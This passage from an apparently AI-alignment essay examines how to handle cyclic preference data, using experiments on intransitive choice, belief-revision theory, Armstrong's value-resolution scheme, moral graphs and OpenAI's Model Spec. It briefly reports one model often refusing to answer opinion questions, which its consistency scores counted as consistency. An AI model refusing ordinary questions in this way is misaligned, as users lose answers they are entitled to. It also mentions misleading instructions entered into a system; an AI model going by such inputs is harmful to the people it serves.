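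The mixture can also change sharply when only a few answers change. Liu and colleagues prove that, when there are no ties, the best policy is a single reply if and only if that reply beats all the others. If the person had changed two of their 60 answers, so that Frank beat Short by 11 to 9, the chatbot would send Frank every time instead of 18% of the time. The mixture also depends on the choice of scale. Zhang and colleagues optimise average log odds instead of average win rates, which would mean sending Frank 14% of the time, Gentle 7% and Short 78%.

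Mixing makes more sense for a crowd. Liu and colleagues value it because training on rewards tends to make a language model settle on one reply, while a mixture leaves room for minority preferences. Under their assumptions, the probability that one reply beats all the others falls as the number of replies n grows, roughly as 1/√n with three labellers and almost as fast as 1/n with a large panel of fixed size. But if such a reply exists, the policy always gives it, even if it wins every comparison by only 51 to 49, so minorities get a share only when the majority preferences form a cycle.

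The mixed policy at least excludes bad replies. Liu and colleagues show that, when there are no ties, replies can be sorted into tiers in exactly one way. Each tier is a single reply or a cycle, and every reply in a higher tier beats every reply in a lower one. The mixed policy uses only the top tier, so a cycle among good replies never leads the chatbot to send an insult.

Whether training reaches the mixture is less clear. The algorithms in both papers repeatedly raise the probability of replies that beat the current model's own. Their convergence proofs apply to the average of the models from all rounds, but the experiments evaluated each round's model separately. The results also depend on whether reply length is corrected for. After three rounds of one algorithm with two-billion-parameter preference models, the language model trained on general preferences won 48.3% of comparisons on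 AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 44.2% for the one trained on Bradley–Terry rewards. But the first model wrote longer replies, and after a correction for length it trailed by 37.7% to 42.2%.

### The money pump

The best-known objection to keeping a cycle is the money pump, in which a trader charges an agent a small fee for each step around the cycle. A related problem arises when a program compares two of the replies and then compares the winner with the third. The reply left out of the first comparison always wins, so whoever sets the order chooses which reply the patient reads.

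The mixed policy avoids the second problem because the developer computes it from all three comparisons at once. It also gives some protection against the pump. No alternative beats the mixture on average, so a system that holds it has no reason to pay for a swap. That protection ends once the system makes the draw. If it draws Frank, it prefers Short and would pay to swap, unless it sticks to the draw despite that preference.

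The money-pump objection has more force against an agent that revises its plan at every step than against a chatbot, which cannot reconsider a reply it has already sent. A developer might forbid the agent to return to an option it has given up, which would stop the trader from leading it around the cycle again. This rule would not help in the version of the pump where the agent sees all the offers in advance and pays at the outset, because that agent never returns to an option. It would have to decide beforehand to refuse every offer, and keep to that decision even when it preferred what was offered. So an agent can safely have cyclic preferences, but only if it sometimes declines to act on them.

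### Reasoning from contradictory rules

Paraconsistent revision changes the logic and keeps the contradiction and the rules that produce it, at least for a while. Coniglio and colleagues illustrate it with a father who tells his children that they may watch television only if they eat dinner, and may eat dinner only if they do their homework, so they may watch television only if they do their homework. The father then adds that today they may watch television without doing their homework.

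T stands for watching television, D for eating dinner and H for doing homework. The rules are T → D and D → H, and Coniglio and colleagues represent the exception as "T and not H". Together these imply both H and not H. In classical logic, this contradiction would imply every other sentence, including that the children may stay up all night. In Coniglio and colleagues' logic, a contradiction about H has this effect only if the agent has marked H as consistent. Without the mark, the father's rule about bedtime is unaffected.

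The contradiction is only an intermediate step in the revision. The agent reverses the order of the Levi identity by first adding the exception and then contracting by "H and not H", using an entrenchment ordering to decide what to remove. Today the exception ranks high, so the agent removes at least one of the two rules. On any other day the rules rank higher, so it removes the exception.

This logic would be of limited use for drawing conclusions from the cycle of replies. It would confine the contradiction to the cycle, but as long as the system keeps transitivity, the same conclusions follow whichever way the cycle runs. To use the cycle's direction, the system has to drop transitivity, and then the three comparisons no longer contradict one another, so classical logic is enough.

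The father's changing priorities suggest a more useful way to keep a cycle. A developer could store all three comparisons in a belief base and consolidate them separately for each patient. For someone in a panic, S over F might rank highest and G over S lowest, and the chatbot would send Short. For someone who has asked for the facts, S over F might rank lowest, and the chatbot would send Frank. The developer would not permanently discard any comparison, but would need an entrenchment ordering for each kind of patient instead of one for all patients.

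## Whether people regard their inconsistent choices as mistakes

The decision to repair or keep the cycle of Frank, Gentle and Short depends partly on what the person who judged the replies would say if they saw it. A repair would do what they want if they called one of their verdicts a mistake, but it would override them if they stood by all three. Better results from training on cleaned data can't show which they would say, because those results don't measure what people think of their own choices.

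Economists have asked people directly whether they regard their inconsistent choices as mistakes, usually using choices between lotteries. Most people who accept transitivity as a rule will change a choice that violates it. But some people keep their cyclic choices, and estimates of how many do so depend heavily on whom the researchers count.

### What people change when they see the conflict

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, call a violation of a rule a mistake if the person would not maintain it after understanding what the rule and their own choices imply. They tested 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, in three steps:

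1. Subjects saw six rules of rational choice, drawn with coloured circles that stood for unspecified lotteries with prizes of up to $30. For each rule, they could let it decide for them or keep the decision for themselves. For example, someone who accepted transitivity, and then chose A over B and B over C, would automatically get A instead of C.
2. They made 33 choices between lotteries, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked because people often break the rules on them.
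3. They saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and the choices they had made. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

Any of these decisions could determine a subject's pay. Most subjects (83%) accepted transitivity, but 43% of those who accepted it then broke it at least once. Across the six rules, people who accepted a rule broke it about as often as people who declined it.

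| Rule | What it requires | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | If A over B and B over C, then A over C | 66% | 5% | 17% | 12% |
| Consistency | The same choice every time | 79% | 0% | 13% | 8% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | The best of three options also wins against either of the others alone | 78% | 2% | 19% | 2% |
| Branch independence | Replacing a part that two lotteries share does not change the choice | 55% | 0% | 41% | 5% |
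| Independence | Mixing both lotteries with the same third one does not change the choice | 34% | 16% | 47% | 3% |
| Stochastic dominance | Choose the lottery with the better chance of beating any given amount | 29% | 21% | 49% | 1% |

The percentages for transitivity come from only 41 conflicts. Subjects changed their choices to fit the rule in 27 of them and dropped the rule in two. The consistency rule covers direct reversals, and no subject resolved such a conflict by simply dropping the rule.

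In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) had 596 Cornell University students make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. When a student's choices formed a cycle, the program showed the options together and asked the student to rank them or tick a box to decline. The 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later received 591 such requests across both sessions and gave a ranking in 73% of them. Each student could have up to three cycles, one for each format in which the choices appeared. The share of these possible cycles that occurred fell from 38% at the start of the first session to 5% at the end of the second.

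Few of the students who declined to rank the options seemed to be defending the cycle in their preferences. Their most common reason was that they didn't know what they preferred (46%). Another 15% said the options were equally good, and 14% found ranking them too hard. However, none of the set answers let students say that they really preferred the options in a circle. They would have had to write that in, and most of the few who wrote something complained of tiredness or difficulty.

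Before making any choices, the students had read about a game-show winner who prefers the first of three prizes to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. About 54% said they could imagine feeling that way. Their answers were almost uncorrelated with the number of such cycles in their own choices.

### Deference to the experimenter

Subjects may change a choice because they think the experimenter wants them to. To check for this, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the reverse of each rule. The reverse of transitivity requires anyone who chooses A over B and B over C to choose C over A. Only 11% of subjects accepted it. In the 22 conflicts that followed, subjects dropped the reversed rule half the time and never simply changed their choices to fit it. Subjects were clearly not following every rule they were shown.

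This control is weaker than it looks because the reversed rules are absurd, so it can't show whether people defer to rules that sound like ones an expert would approve of. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suggest that the absurd rules may also have made the sensible ones look better. In their own experiment, which left out the reversed rules, 68% of subjects accepted transitivity.

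As a check, Benjamin and colleagues also asked students to reconsider pairs of choices that were already consistent. Students changed these only 2% of the time, so the request alone did not cause the revisions. But students whose choices formed a cycle saw a message that the researchers "could not figure out how to rank" their options, which hints that students were expected to give a ranking.

Subjects often kept breaking the independence rule after accepting it, which is some evidence against simple deference. Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated the test of independence online with 500 people, who changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts, the same rate as for the reverse of the rule. People with below-average scores on a test of cognitive reflection changed their choices about twice as often as they dropped the rule, while people with above-average scores did each about equally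 often. So following the rule is not always the more reflective response, at least for a rule as complicated as independence.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original laboratory data with methods that account for repeated answers from the same person. For each rule, they tested whether subjects changed their choices to fit it more often than to fit its reverse. The difference was statistically significant only for transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. Consistency may have failed this test only because so few people had accepted its reverse.

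Bayle and colleagues also ran a preregistered replication with 451 new participants, but it tested only the rule about irrelevant alternatives. They left out transitivity because too few people both accept its reverse and violate it to allow a comparison. The effect was in the same direction as in the original study but much smaller. Participants corrected 21% of their violations of the rule and 7% of their violations of its reverse, compared with 71% and 17% in the original data. About half of the new participants had accepted the reversed rule, which suggests that many were not paying close attention.

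The evidence that people regard their violations of transitivity in this design as mistakes therefore still comes from the original 110 subjects. Bayle and colleagues point out another weakness. In two of the three sets of lotteries that tested transitivity, one option was clearly better than the others, with a higher expected payout and less risk of a poor result. A cycle among such options is probably a slip, which people will readily correct once they see it. The person who judged the three replies had to trade candour against warmth and reading time, so their cycle may be harder to dismiss as a slip.

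### People who never accepted the rule

Nielsen and Rehbeck let people reconsider a violation only if they had accepted the rule beforehand. This excludes anyone who rejected transitivity from the start and then made cyclic choices, although such a person is the clearest example of someone a repair would override.

Herweg and colleagues included these people. They also chose lotteries that give people a reason to break the rules, namely the wish to avoid regret. Three of their lotteries show how this can produce a cycle. A single random draw decides which column pays out:

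| Lottery | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| M | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| N | €9 | €9 | €9 |

Someone might choose option M over option L to avoid getting €5 when they could have had €14, and N over M to avoid getting €3 when they could have had €9. The same person might then choose L over N to avoid getting €9 when they could have had €24. In a 1991 experiment that Herweg and colleagues cite, 21 of 100 subjects made this cycle of choices.

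Someone who defends cyclic preferences can appeal to regret, because regret makes the weight of an outcome depend on the alternative. One objection is that "€9 after missing €24" and "€9 after missing €3" are different outcomes. If we describe the options that finely, no option appears in two comparisons and the cycle disappears. Regret also does little to support the cycle of Frank, Gentle and Short, because a patient who receives one reply never sees the others.

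Herweg and colleagues showed 237 subjects all the choices that bore on a rule, whether or not they had broken it, and let them revise everything at once. They call a violation a mistake if the subject ended up accepting the rule and following it, and intentional if the subject ended up declining the rule and still breaking it. Of the 67 subjects who initially broke transitivity, 30 did so intentionally and 11 by mistake. The other 26 fitted neither definition, for example because they accepted the rule but continued to break it. Intentional violations therefore made up 73% of the 41 classified cases. When Herweg and colleagues counted only subjects who had accepted transitivity at the start, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did, the figure fell to 43%, too close to half to show that either kind was more common.

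The 73% probably overstates how many people reject transitivity. About 70% of the violations that Herweg and colleagues call intentional, across all four rules they tested, came from subjects who had declined the rule at the start and never changed that decision. Declining a rule in these experiments means preferring to make one's own choice. Someone who believes in transitivity could do that, perhaps because they expected to follow it anyway. If they then broke the rule and didn't bother to revise anything, Herweg and colleagues would count them as rejecting it.

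Still, even among people who had accepted transitivity, mistakes made up well under half of the violations in this experiment. The two studies differ in their lotteries, instructions and revision screens, so it is hard to say which difference mattered most. The regret-inducing lotteries may have contributed, because they gave people an argument for each choice. But the result did not depend on showing how the outcomes lined up. When Herweg and colleagues gave another 112 subjects the plainer display that Nielsen and Rehbeck had used, intentional violations made up 83% of the clear cases for transitivity.

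### Cycles made of fast choices

Response times offer evidence that does not depend on asking people about rules. People tend to choose more slowly and less consistently when two options seem almost equally good than when one seems clearly better. If cycles came from random error, most of them should therefore contain at least one slow choice.

*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) analyzes data from two earlier experiments, in which 60 and 30 people chose repeatedly between lotteries. A choice counted as fast if it took less than that person's median time. Cycles that contained only fast choices made up 54% of the violations of transitivity in the first experiment and 90% in the second.

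The 2023 version of *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* develops a stricter test. It establishes a preference for A over B only if, for every possible time limit, the person chose A within the limit at least as often as they chose B:

p(A, B) × F(A, B)(t) ≥ p(B, A) × F(B, A)(t) for every t

Here p(A, B) is the share of choices that went to A, and F(A, B)(t) is the share of those that took no longer than t. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that if errors average out to zero and closer choices take longer, transitive preferences with random error cannot produce a cycle of preferences established this way. On average, 19% of a person's violations passed the test in the first experiment and 40% in the second. The remaining violations may or may not be noise.

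Short won 11 of the 20 judgements against Frank. If we applied the test directly to these judgements and the quickest had gone to Frank, Short's majority would fail, because Frank would lead by one to nil at that time limit. Such a narrow majority passes only if the person was about as quick to choose Short as to choose Frank. The theorem also applies to exact frequencies, while the people in these experiments saw each pair only 12 or 20 times under the same conditions, so chance could still account for some of the cycles that passed.

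By contrast, *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) describes violations of transitivity as rare and debated. Both data sets that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues used came from experiments designed to study such violations, so they provide little evidence about how common cycles are elsewhere.

A cycle that is not noise can still be a mistake in Nielsen and Rehbeck's sense. One of the most frequent cycles in the first experiment involved three lotteries:

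| Lottery | Prize | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| X | $22.89 | 9 in 24 |
| Y | $21.62 | 10 in 24 |
| Z | $20.35 | 11 in 24 |

People with this cycle preferred Z to Y and Y to X, each time giving up $1.27 for a slightly better chance of winning. But they preferred X to Z, which reverses both trades at once. The candidate in the money-pump story reasons similarly. Such a person has a stable habit of making small trades without adding them up. They might well disown the result if someone showed it to them, but we can't tell from response times alone whether they would.

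### How entrenched the rule is

These experiments can be read as measuring entrenchment. When transitivity is a sentence T in the belief base, the ring can be repaired by giving up either a comparison or T. Subjects had much the same options on Nielsen and Rehbeck's revision screen. In most of the 41 conflicts, T was more entrenched than at least one of the choices that conflicted with it.

That is fairly easy to satisfy when one of the choices is a careless one about a few dollars. The result does not carry over to a cycle in which the person is confident of every comparison. Someone might change a lottery choice to keep their preferences transitive, but reject transitivity rather than change any of three considered verdicts about who should receive a kidney. None of these experiments tested moral choices, and people may have reasons for a moral verdict that they would defend against any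 general rule.

The 17% of conflicts that subjects left alone don't fit consolidation, which always returns a consistent base. Fatigue may explain some of them. Across all six rules, subjects left 31% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity to revise and 40% at their last, although that difference could be due to chance. In a version where declining a rule cost $1, the figures were 33% and 65%, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

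Other subjects may have wanted to make an exception to transitivity for these three lotteries, but the screen only let them keep the rule for all their choices or drop it for all of them. Someone who accepted the rule in general but rejected it here would have had to leave the conflict unresolved. Developers who built transitivity into the logic would rule out such an exception in advance.

People who clearly decide to keep the rule must still choose which comparison to drop, and Nielsen and Rehbeck's percentages don't show which one people changed. A ranking like the one Benjamin and colleagues asked for does show this, but the answers may not last. Their students averaged 1.1 cycles at the start of the first session and 0.1 at the end, but 0.8 when they came back. Among students who saw the same amounts of money both times, revised choices agreed between sessions somewhat more often than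 initial choices did (77.7% versus 72.5%).

When the students revised choices that differed only because of how the program presented the options, 46% said they had made a mistake at first, but 38% said that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. A revised ranking may therefore record a new preference instead of uncovering an old one. A person's meta-preferences might help show which comparison they would disown, but these experiments did not include questions about them.

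A developer could run a version of this test on the person who judged the three replies. The developer would show the person all three verdicts and explain why no ranking fits them. The person could then change a verdict, make an exception to transitivity for these replies, keep all three verdicts as they are, or say they are unsure. The developer should also include some consistent sets of verdicts, to measure how often people change their answers simply because someone asked. The developer should repeat the question a few weeks later before treating the answer as settled.

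## Where an entrenchment ordering for values could come from

Suppose the person reviews all three verdicts on Frank, Gentle and Short, accepts transitivity, and agrees that one verdict must be dropped. Under AGM theory, the person can drop the least entrenched verdict, but the theory provides no way to identify it. The entrenchment postulates only require the ranking to be orderly, and Haret and Wallner's audit can only recover a ranking that a repair script already follows.

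A developer could look for the ranking in the person's own meta-preferences, in other people's judgements about which values are wiser, in a written list of priorities, or in the data. These sources can give different answers even for three replies.

### Weights and meta-preferences

Stuart Armstrong's *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* (2018) describes how an AI could turn one person's contradictory values into a single reward function. He wants an adequate result, one that avoids outcomes the person would now call disastrous and gives strongly held values a strong influence. He thinks the search for an elegant theory has led people to ignore large parts of what humans value.

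In this scheme, a value is any statement that the person might agree with, such as "I like eating bacon" or "I want to keep slim". The AI estimates two quantities. The weight W(v), between 0 and 1, is how far the person accepts the value v. The endorsement E(v, x) is how far v approves or disapproves of x, where x can be a reward, such as a score for slimness, or another value. The AI then adds up the rewards:

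total = Σ max(0, Σ W(v) × E(v, R)) × R

The outer sum runs over the rewards R and the inner sum over the values v. The floor at zero is needed for values such as "I'm not worried about my weight". Someone who holds that value wants slimness to count for less but doesn't want to be fat, so the value can cancel the slimness reward but can't make it negative.

Meta-preferences adjust the weights before this sum. The AI puts all the values in some order and works through them, adding to each weight the endorsements from values earlier in the order:

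W′(v) = max(0, W(v) + Σ W′(u) × E(u, v))

The sum runs over the values u that come before v. The AI repeats this for every possible order and averages the results, so the calculation always ends, even if the values refer to one another in a circle.

A developer could use the adjusted weights as an entrenchment ordering. Suppose the person accepts F over G with weight 0.8, S over F with 0.5 and G over S with 0.3. Consolidation gives up G over S, and the chatbot sends Short. Now add the person's wish that reading time did not affect the choice, with weight 0.6 and an endorsement of −1 for S over F. In half of all orders, the wish comes first and reduces S over F to zero. S over F keeps its 0.5 in the other half, so its average is 0.25, which is now the lowest of the three. The repair therefore drops S over F, and the chatbot sends Frank. The method works best in cases like this, where the person's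 own opinion of their preferences determines which one to give up.

Another problem with the averaging is that a single meta-preference can remove at most half of a disowned value's weight, because that value still comes first in half of the orders. If G over S had a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.3, S over F would survive with a weight of 0.25, however firmly the person disowned it.

The final sum can also overturn more comparisons than necessary. If each comparison added one point to the winner and subtracted one from the loser, weighted by its margin, the totals would rank the replies F, S, G. HodgeRank gives the same order, which overturns two verdicts when overturning one would be enough. Anyone who wants to avoid losing comparisons needlessly would do better to take the weights from Armstrong and use consolidation for the repair.

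### Opinions the person has not formed yet

Often a person has no view about the conflict, so there is no weight to estimate. Armstrong's example is someone who has never thought about liposuction as a way of staying slim. Describing it first as cheating for lazy people would turn them against it, while describing it as an efficient shortcut would win them over. He proposes that the AI use the average weight the person would give the value across possible futures in which they think about the question and the AI does not steer them. He admits that defining those futures is a critical problem he has not solved.

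This average is close to what Gärdenfors meant by entrenchment, since it measures how well a value holds up when the person reconsiders it. But a value can fade for different reasons. Someone who becomes slim and finds it makes no difference has learned something about what they want. Armstrong would also lower the weight of slimness for a person who will find dieting unpleasant and soon give up, though many dieters would call this the weakness they wanted help with. Similarly, if the judge of the three replies is likely to grow impatient with long messages, the predicted weight of S over F rises, even though the judge's meta-preference was meant to guard against that impatience.

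Armstrong's later version of the scheme starts with smaller pieces, which he calls partial preferences. Each compares two situations that differ in only one respect, as in "I wish I was rich". The AI finds these preferences in the person's mental models by asking short hypothetical questions. It weights them by intensity, giving less weight to those about situations far from ordinary life. It then adds most of them together, but preferences about what kind of person to be may need a different rule, under which a high score on one does little to offset a low score on another.

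Meta-preferences in this version refer only to preferences below them, so averaging over orders is unnecessary. A strong enough meta-preference can remove a preference altogether, but a weak one need not prevail. For example, a vague wish to live by some formal standard would not override a strong love for a particular person. Meta-preferences that refer to themselves remain an unsolved problem, as does people's common tendency to reject any account of their values because a machine produced it.

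### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, objects that such a scheme could fix people's values before they have thought them through, because Armstrong builds the reward function from the preferences and meta-preferences a person has now. Different people's present meta-preferences lead to different conclusions, so if there are moral truths to discover, many people's probably lead away from them. A powerful AI would then spend most of the world's resources on a mistake. Dai hopes that philosophers will first agree on how to do philosophy, as scientists largely agree on how to do science. Failing that, he wants countries to coordinate so that competition does not force the decision.

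Armstrong answers that he would give a person's ordinary preferences more weight where their meta-preferences were bad. He says he would also defer to a moral theory if someone had compelling reasons for it, but he thinks that very unlikely. The first answer loses part of the scheme's appeal, because somebody has to decide which meta-preferences are bad, and that decision is a ranking from outside the person.

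The objection is strongest against a fixed reward function, which Armstrong wants because it would stay stable as an AI improves itself. An entrenchment ordering doesn't have to be permanent. A developer who stores the original comparisons with the ranking can repeat the repair after the person has reconsidered. This only partly answers the objection, because the system acts on the first ranking in the meantime, and its actions may influence the person's later views.

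### Asking which value is wiser

Other people may have already thought about the conflict. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord et al., 2024) collects their judgements in a moral graph, in which each point is a value and each arrow runs from one value to another judged wiser.

They define a value by what a person attends to when choosing, leaving out practical criteria such as whether a restaurant is open. One value is wiser than another in a given context if someone who learns to choose by the first no longer needs the second. This can happen because the first value clarifies what mattered about the second, or because it balances the second against other concerns.

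In their study, 500 people, representative of the United States by age, sex and politics, each chose one of three contentious questions put to a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about abortion. GPT-4 interviewed them about what the chatbot should attend to in its answer and wrote the result on a card. It also wrote stories in which a fictional person moves from one value to another, and participants said whether that person had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, and 89% of participants thought their own value's position in it was fair.

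Klingefjord and colleagues found the winning values with PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages. A value scores highly if other high-scoring values point to it, so expertise can count for more than popularity. Among women who had considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". As the researchers included more participants' judgements, this value rose to first place by PageRank but slipped slightly by direct votes. This is only one value in one scenario, but it shows how such a ranking could improve on a vote count.

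PageRank can also contradict the judgements it is based on. Suppose five values point to A, and A points to B, C and D. With the usual settings, A scores about twice as high as B, although people judged B to be wiser than A. A developer who wants an entrenchment ordering should base it on the arrows rather than the scores.

The researchers found only one small cycle. This is limited evidence of agreement, because 100 arrows can cover fewer than 3% of the 3,570 pairs that 85 values form. The stories may also have swayed people, as Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge. A developer could check for this by showing a second group the same stories in reverse.

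For the three replies, the context might be "when advising someone in distress", and the values would be candour, warmth and brevity. None of these makes another unnecessary, so participants might draw no arrows among them. They might agree on a fourth value that balances all three, such as telling frightened people first what they need to do. That could settle which reply to give patients in distress without a ranking of the original three values. But this value would come from the participants, and the person who judged the replies might not share it.

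### Written priorities

A company can write the ranking itself. OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised it around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

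OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach, but it does not rank users' wishes highest. In its chain of command, OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model within the limits set by both. According to the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, only instructions in the Spec itself can have the highest level of authority, called root. Users can explicitly override principles at the user level, and guidelines are weak defaults that can be overridden even without an explicit request. Van Benthem and Liu observed that people often settle conflicting commands by ranking whoever issued them, and the chain of command works in much the same way.

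Anyone can read written levels, see when they change, and argue about the change, which nobody could do with a ranking implicit in a reward model's training data. For example, the October revision moved the principle about controlling and communicating side effects from root to user level. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he reports an AI model's assessment that it makes no practical difference.

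The chain of command does not help with the ring, because all three comparisons come from the same person and have the same authority. Faithfulness to intent does not help either, because the contradiction is in what the person wants. The five values could also conflict here, since honesty might favour Frank and care might favour Gentle. Mowshowitz finds the values "frequently in conflict" and complains that many of the new examples have answers that are too easy to show what to do in hard cases. An example shows which of two principles is more entrenched only if the model has to break one of them.

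The Model Spec also opposes predicted weights. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out that the user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its forecast of the user's decision as a decision the user has made. Armstrong's AI would put such forecasts into the weights. OpenAI's rule is safer for a chatbot that can ask the user, but a system that must act when nobody is available to answer has little except forecasts to guide it.

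### Frequency and confidence

Counts in the data are the easiest source to use, because they require no further questions. For the three replies, they make F over G the most entrenched preference, G over S the next and S over F the least. The chatbot therefore gives up S over F and sends Frank. But a count records how regularly the person chose one reply over another, not how much depended on the choice.

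Suppose Frank was slightly better than Gentle in 18 judgements and slightly worse in two. Each of these differences counts as one point, as does each difference between Gentle and Short. In 11 of the 20 judgements between Short and Frank, the person pictured a panicking patient who might stop reading before the advice to go to hospital, so Short was better by ten points each time. Frank was better by one point in the other nine.

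| Comparison | Judgements for and against | Average advantage in points |
|---|---|---|
| F over G | 18 and 2 | 0.80 |
| G over S | 12 and 8 | 0.20 |
| S over F | 11 and 9 | 5.05 |

The least frequent comparison is now the most important by a wide margin. If we rank the comparisons by importance, we give up G over S and send Short. The 60 recorded choices would look the same if every choice had mattered equally to this person. Comparison data usually lack the numbers in the last column.

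A model's confidence, which ContraSolver uses to rank comparisons, has a similar limitation, since a judge can be very sure about something trivial.

Gupta and colleagues would look for the ranking in a language model's training text, treating widely shared views as more entrenched than disputed ones. They find that tools for detecting contradiction and consequence inside a network are missing, and AGM theory needs both. A developer has to detect contradictions to find the sets of beliefs that need repair, and consequences to check that no belief ranks above one that follows from it.

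Their own results also suggest that training on text alone leaves a model without firm views. On their scale, 100 means a model takes the same position however the question is framed. A version of GLM-4.5-Air trained only on text, with no later training in how to behave, scored 7. Claude Haiku 3.5 scored highest among the models they tested in 2025, at 69, but it often refused to answer, and refusing both sides of an issue counts as full consistency.

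Models were also more consistent on well-known issues than on obscure ones, which Gupta and colleagues tentatively attribute to later training that emphasizes prominent issues. A ranking taken from text could also be biased toward prominent issues. Few people write that a nurse should not mock a frightened patient, because hardly anyone disagrees, so text would provide little evidence of how important this is.

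### Comparisons or the reasons behind them

So far the belief base has contained mainly comparisons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences fail to capture the meaning of the values behind them. For example, "F over G" does not show whether the person chose Frank for its candour or because they disliked Gentle's tone. Klingefjord and colleagues point to philosophers who worked out how preferences could be calculated from underlying values. A developer could therefore put the reasons in the base and derive the comparisons from them.

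For the three replies, the reasons are that candour favours Frank, warmth favours Gentle and brevity favours Short. These don't contradict one another. The contradiction appears only when the base also includes the priorities that the choices suggest:

- Candour matters more than warmth.
- Warmth matters more than brevity.
- Brevity matters more than candour.

The cycle is now among the reasons instead of the replies. This can still be progress, because people can often say when a reason applies, which the comparisons alone didn't show. If brevity matters more than candour only for patients in a panic, and candour matters more than warmth only for calm patients, then the three priorities never all apply to the same kind of patient, and the cycle disappears.

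Storing reasons also makes it easier to update the model when a person changes their mind. Suppose someone chose the shorter reply in 300 comparisons because it was quicker to read, and later rejects that reason. Removing the reason from the base also removes all 300 comparisons, except any that another reason supports. If the base held only comparisons, each would stay until it conflicted with something else.

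Getting the reasons right is difficult. In the moral graph study, 97% of participants arrived at a card that stated a value, but GPT-4 conducted the interviews and wrote the cards, so some of the wording came from the model. People may also explain a choice with a reason they came up with afterwards. Keeping the comparisons as well would be prudent, so that a reason that fails to predict someone's choices shows up as a conflict.

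Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise the deeper problem that some values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them. There may then be no fact about whether candour matters more to this person than warmth, or whether the two matter equally. An entrenchment ordering that satisfies Gärdenfors's postulates has to compare every pair, so it would include a comparison that has no basis in the person's values.

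"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that AI systems follow standards suited to their social role, negotiated by the people affected, instead of aiming to satisfy preferences. A standard for medical chatbots might put candour first whenever a symptom could be dangerous. This would rank the reasons for one kind of case, and nobody would need to know how they rank in the person's life as a whole. OpenAI's value of care is partly similar, since Newsroom America reports that it includes following relevant professional norms.

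### When the ranking is itself a cycle

If the person stands by all three priorities for the same kind of patient, the entrenchment ordering is cyclic and AGM theory does not apply. Consolidating the priorities would require ranking them, and that ranking could also be cyclic.

Armstrong's average over orders avoids this regress, but it does not always produce a decision. For example, if three meta-preferences form a ring, each with weight 1 and each disapproving completely of the next, then in any order two keep their full weight and one falls to zero. Each averages two thirds over the six orders, so they tie. One reader of Armstrong's proposal suggested building levels instead, with the values on each level judging only those on the level below, and noted that the results might never settle. In this example they don't settle, because all three weights alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

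The moral graph doesn't resolve cycles either. Klingefjord and colleagues found one cycle, ignored its arrows, and write that their process has "no answer what to do with these cycles". They expect cycles where one side can win only if another loses, and suggest holding a vote or training separate models for different people. Neither would resolve a cycle within one person's priorities.

A developer could instead place everything in the ring on the same level of the ranking. That restores transitivity without favouring any of the three priorities or changing the rest of the ranking. But consolidation then keeps none of the three comparisons, so the chatbot would have to ask the person which reply to send, or follow a professional standard that does not depend on the person's ranking.

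## Repeated revision and unreliable input

A deployed chatbot receives corrections for months, and some are wrong. People change their minds and change them back, a tired labeller picks the wrong reply, and someone occasionally enters an instruction meant to mislead the system. An entrenchment ordering determines what to give up after one correction, but the correction may also change the ordering, and AGM theory has no rule for how the ordering should change.

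### What one-step revision leaves open

In this example, the value model ranks the six orders of Frank, Gentle and Short by how plausible each is as the person's true order. The most plausible is F, G, S, and the others are less plausible the more of its pairs they reverse.

| Plausibility | Orders |
|---|---|
| Highest | F, G, S |
| Second | G, F, S and F, S, G |
| Third | G, S, F and S, F, G |
| Lowest | S, G, F |

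To revise, the model keeps the most plausible orders in which the new comparison holds and accepts whatever those orders agree on. *Iterated Belief Revision, Revised* (Jin and Thielscher, 2006) cites theorems showing that every operator satisfying the basic and supplementary AGM postulates works this way under some ranking.

If the person reports S over F, the model keeps the orders G, S, F and S, F, G. If the person says the next day that this was a slip and that Frank is better after all, the model must find the most plausible order with F above S. The AGM postulates determined only which orders came top after the first correction and left the ranking of the other four open. They would therefore allow the model to pick G, F, S, and the chatbot could switch from Frank to Gentle because of a slip that the person had withdrawn.

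Friedman and Halpern (2018), in *Belief Revision*, attribute the gap to the notation. K ∗ p depends only on the belief set K and the input p, but the result of a revision also depends on how strongly the agent holds each belief, and there is no reason to expect those strengths to stay the same afterward. The usual remedy is to revise a belief state, which contains both the beliefs and their ranking by strength. Each revision then produces a new ranking, which the next revision uses.

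### The Darwiche–Pearl postulates

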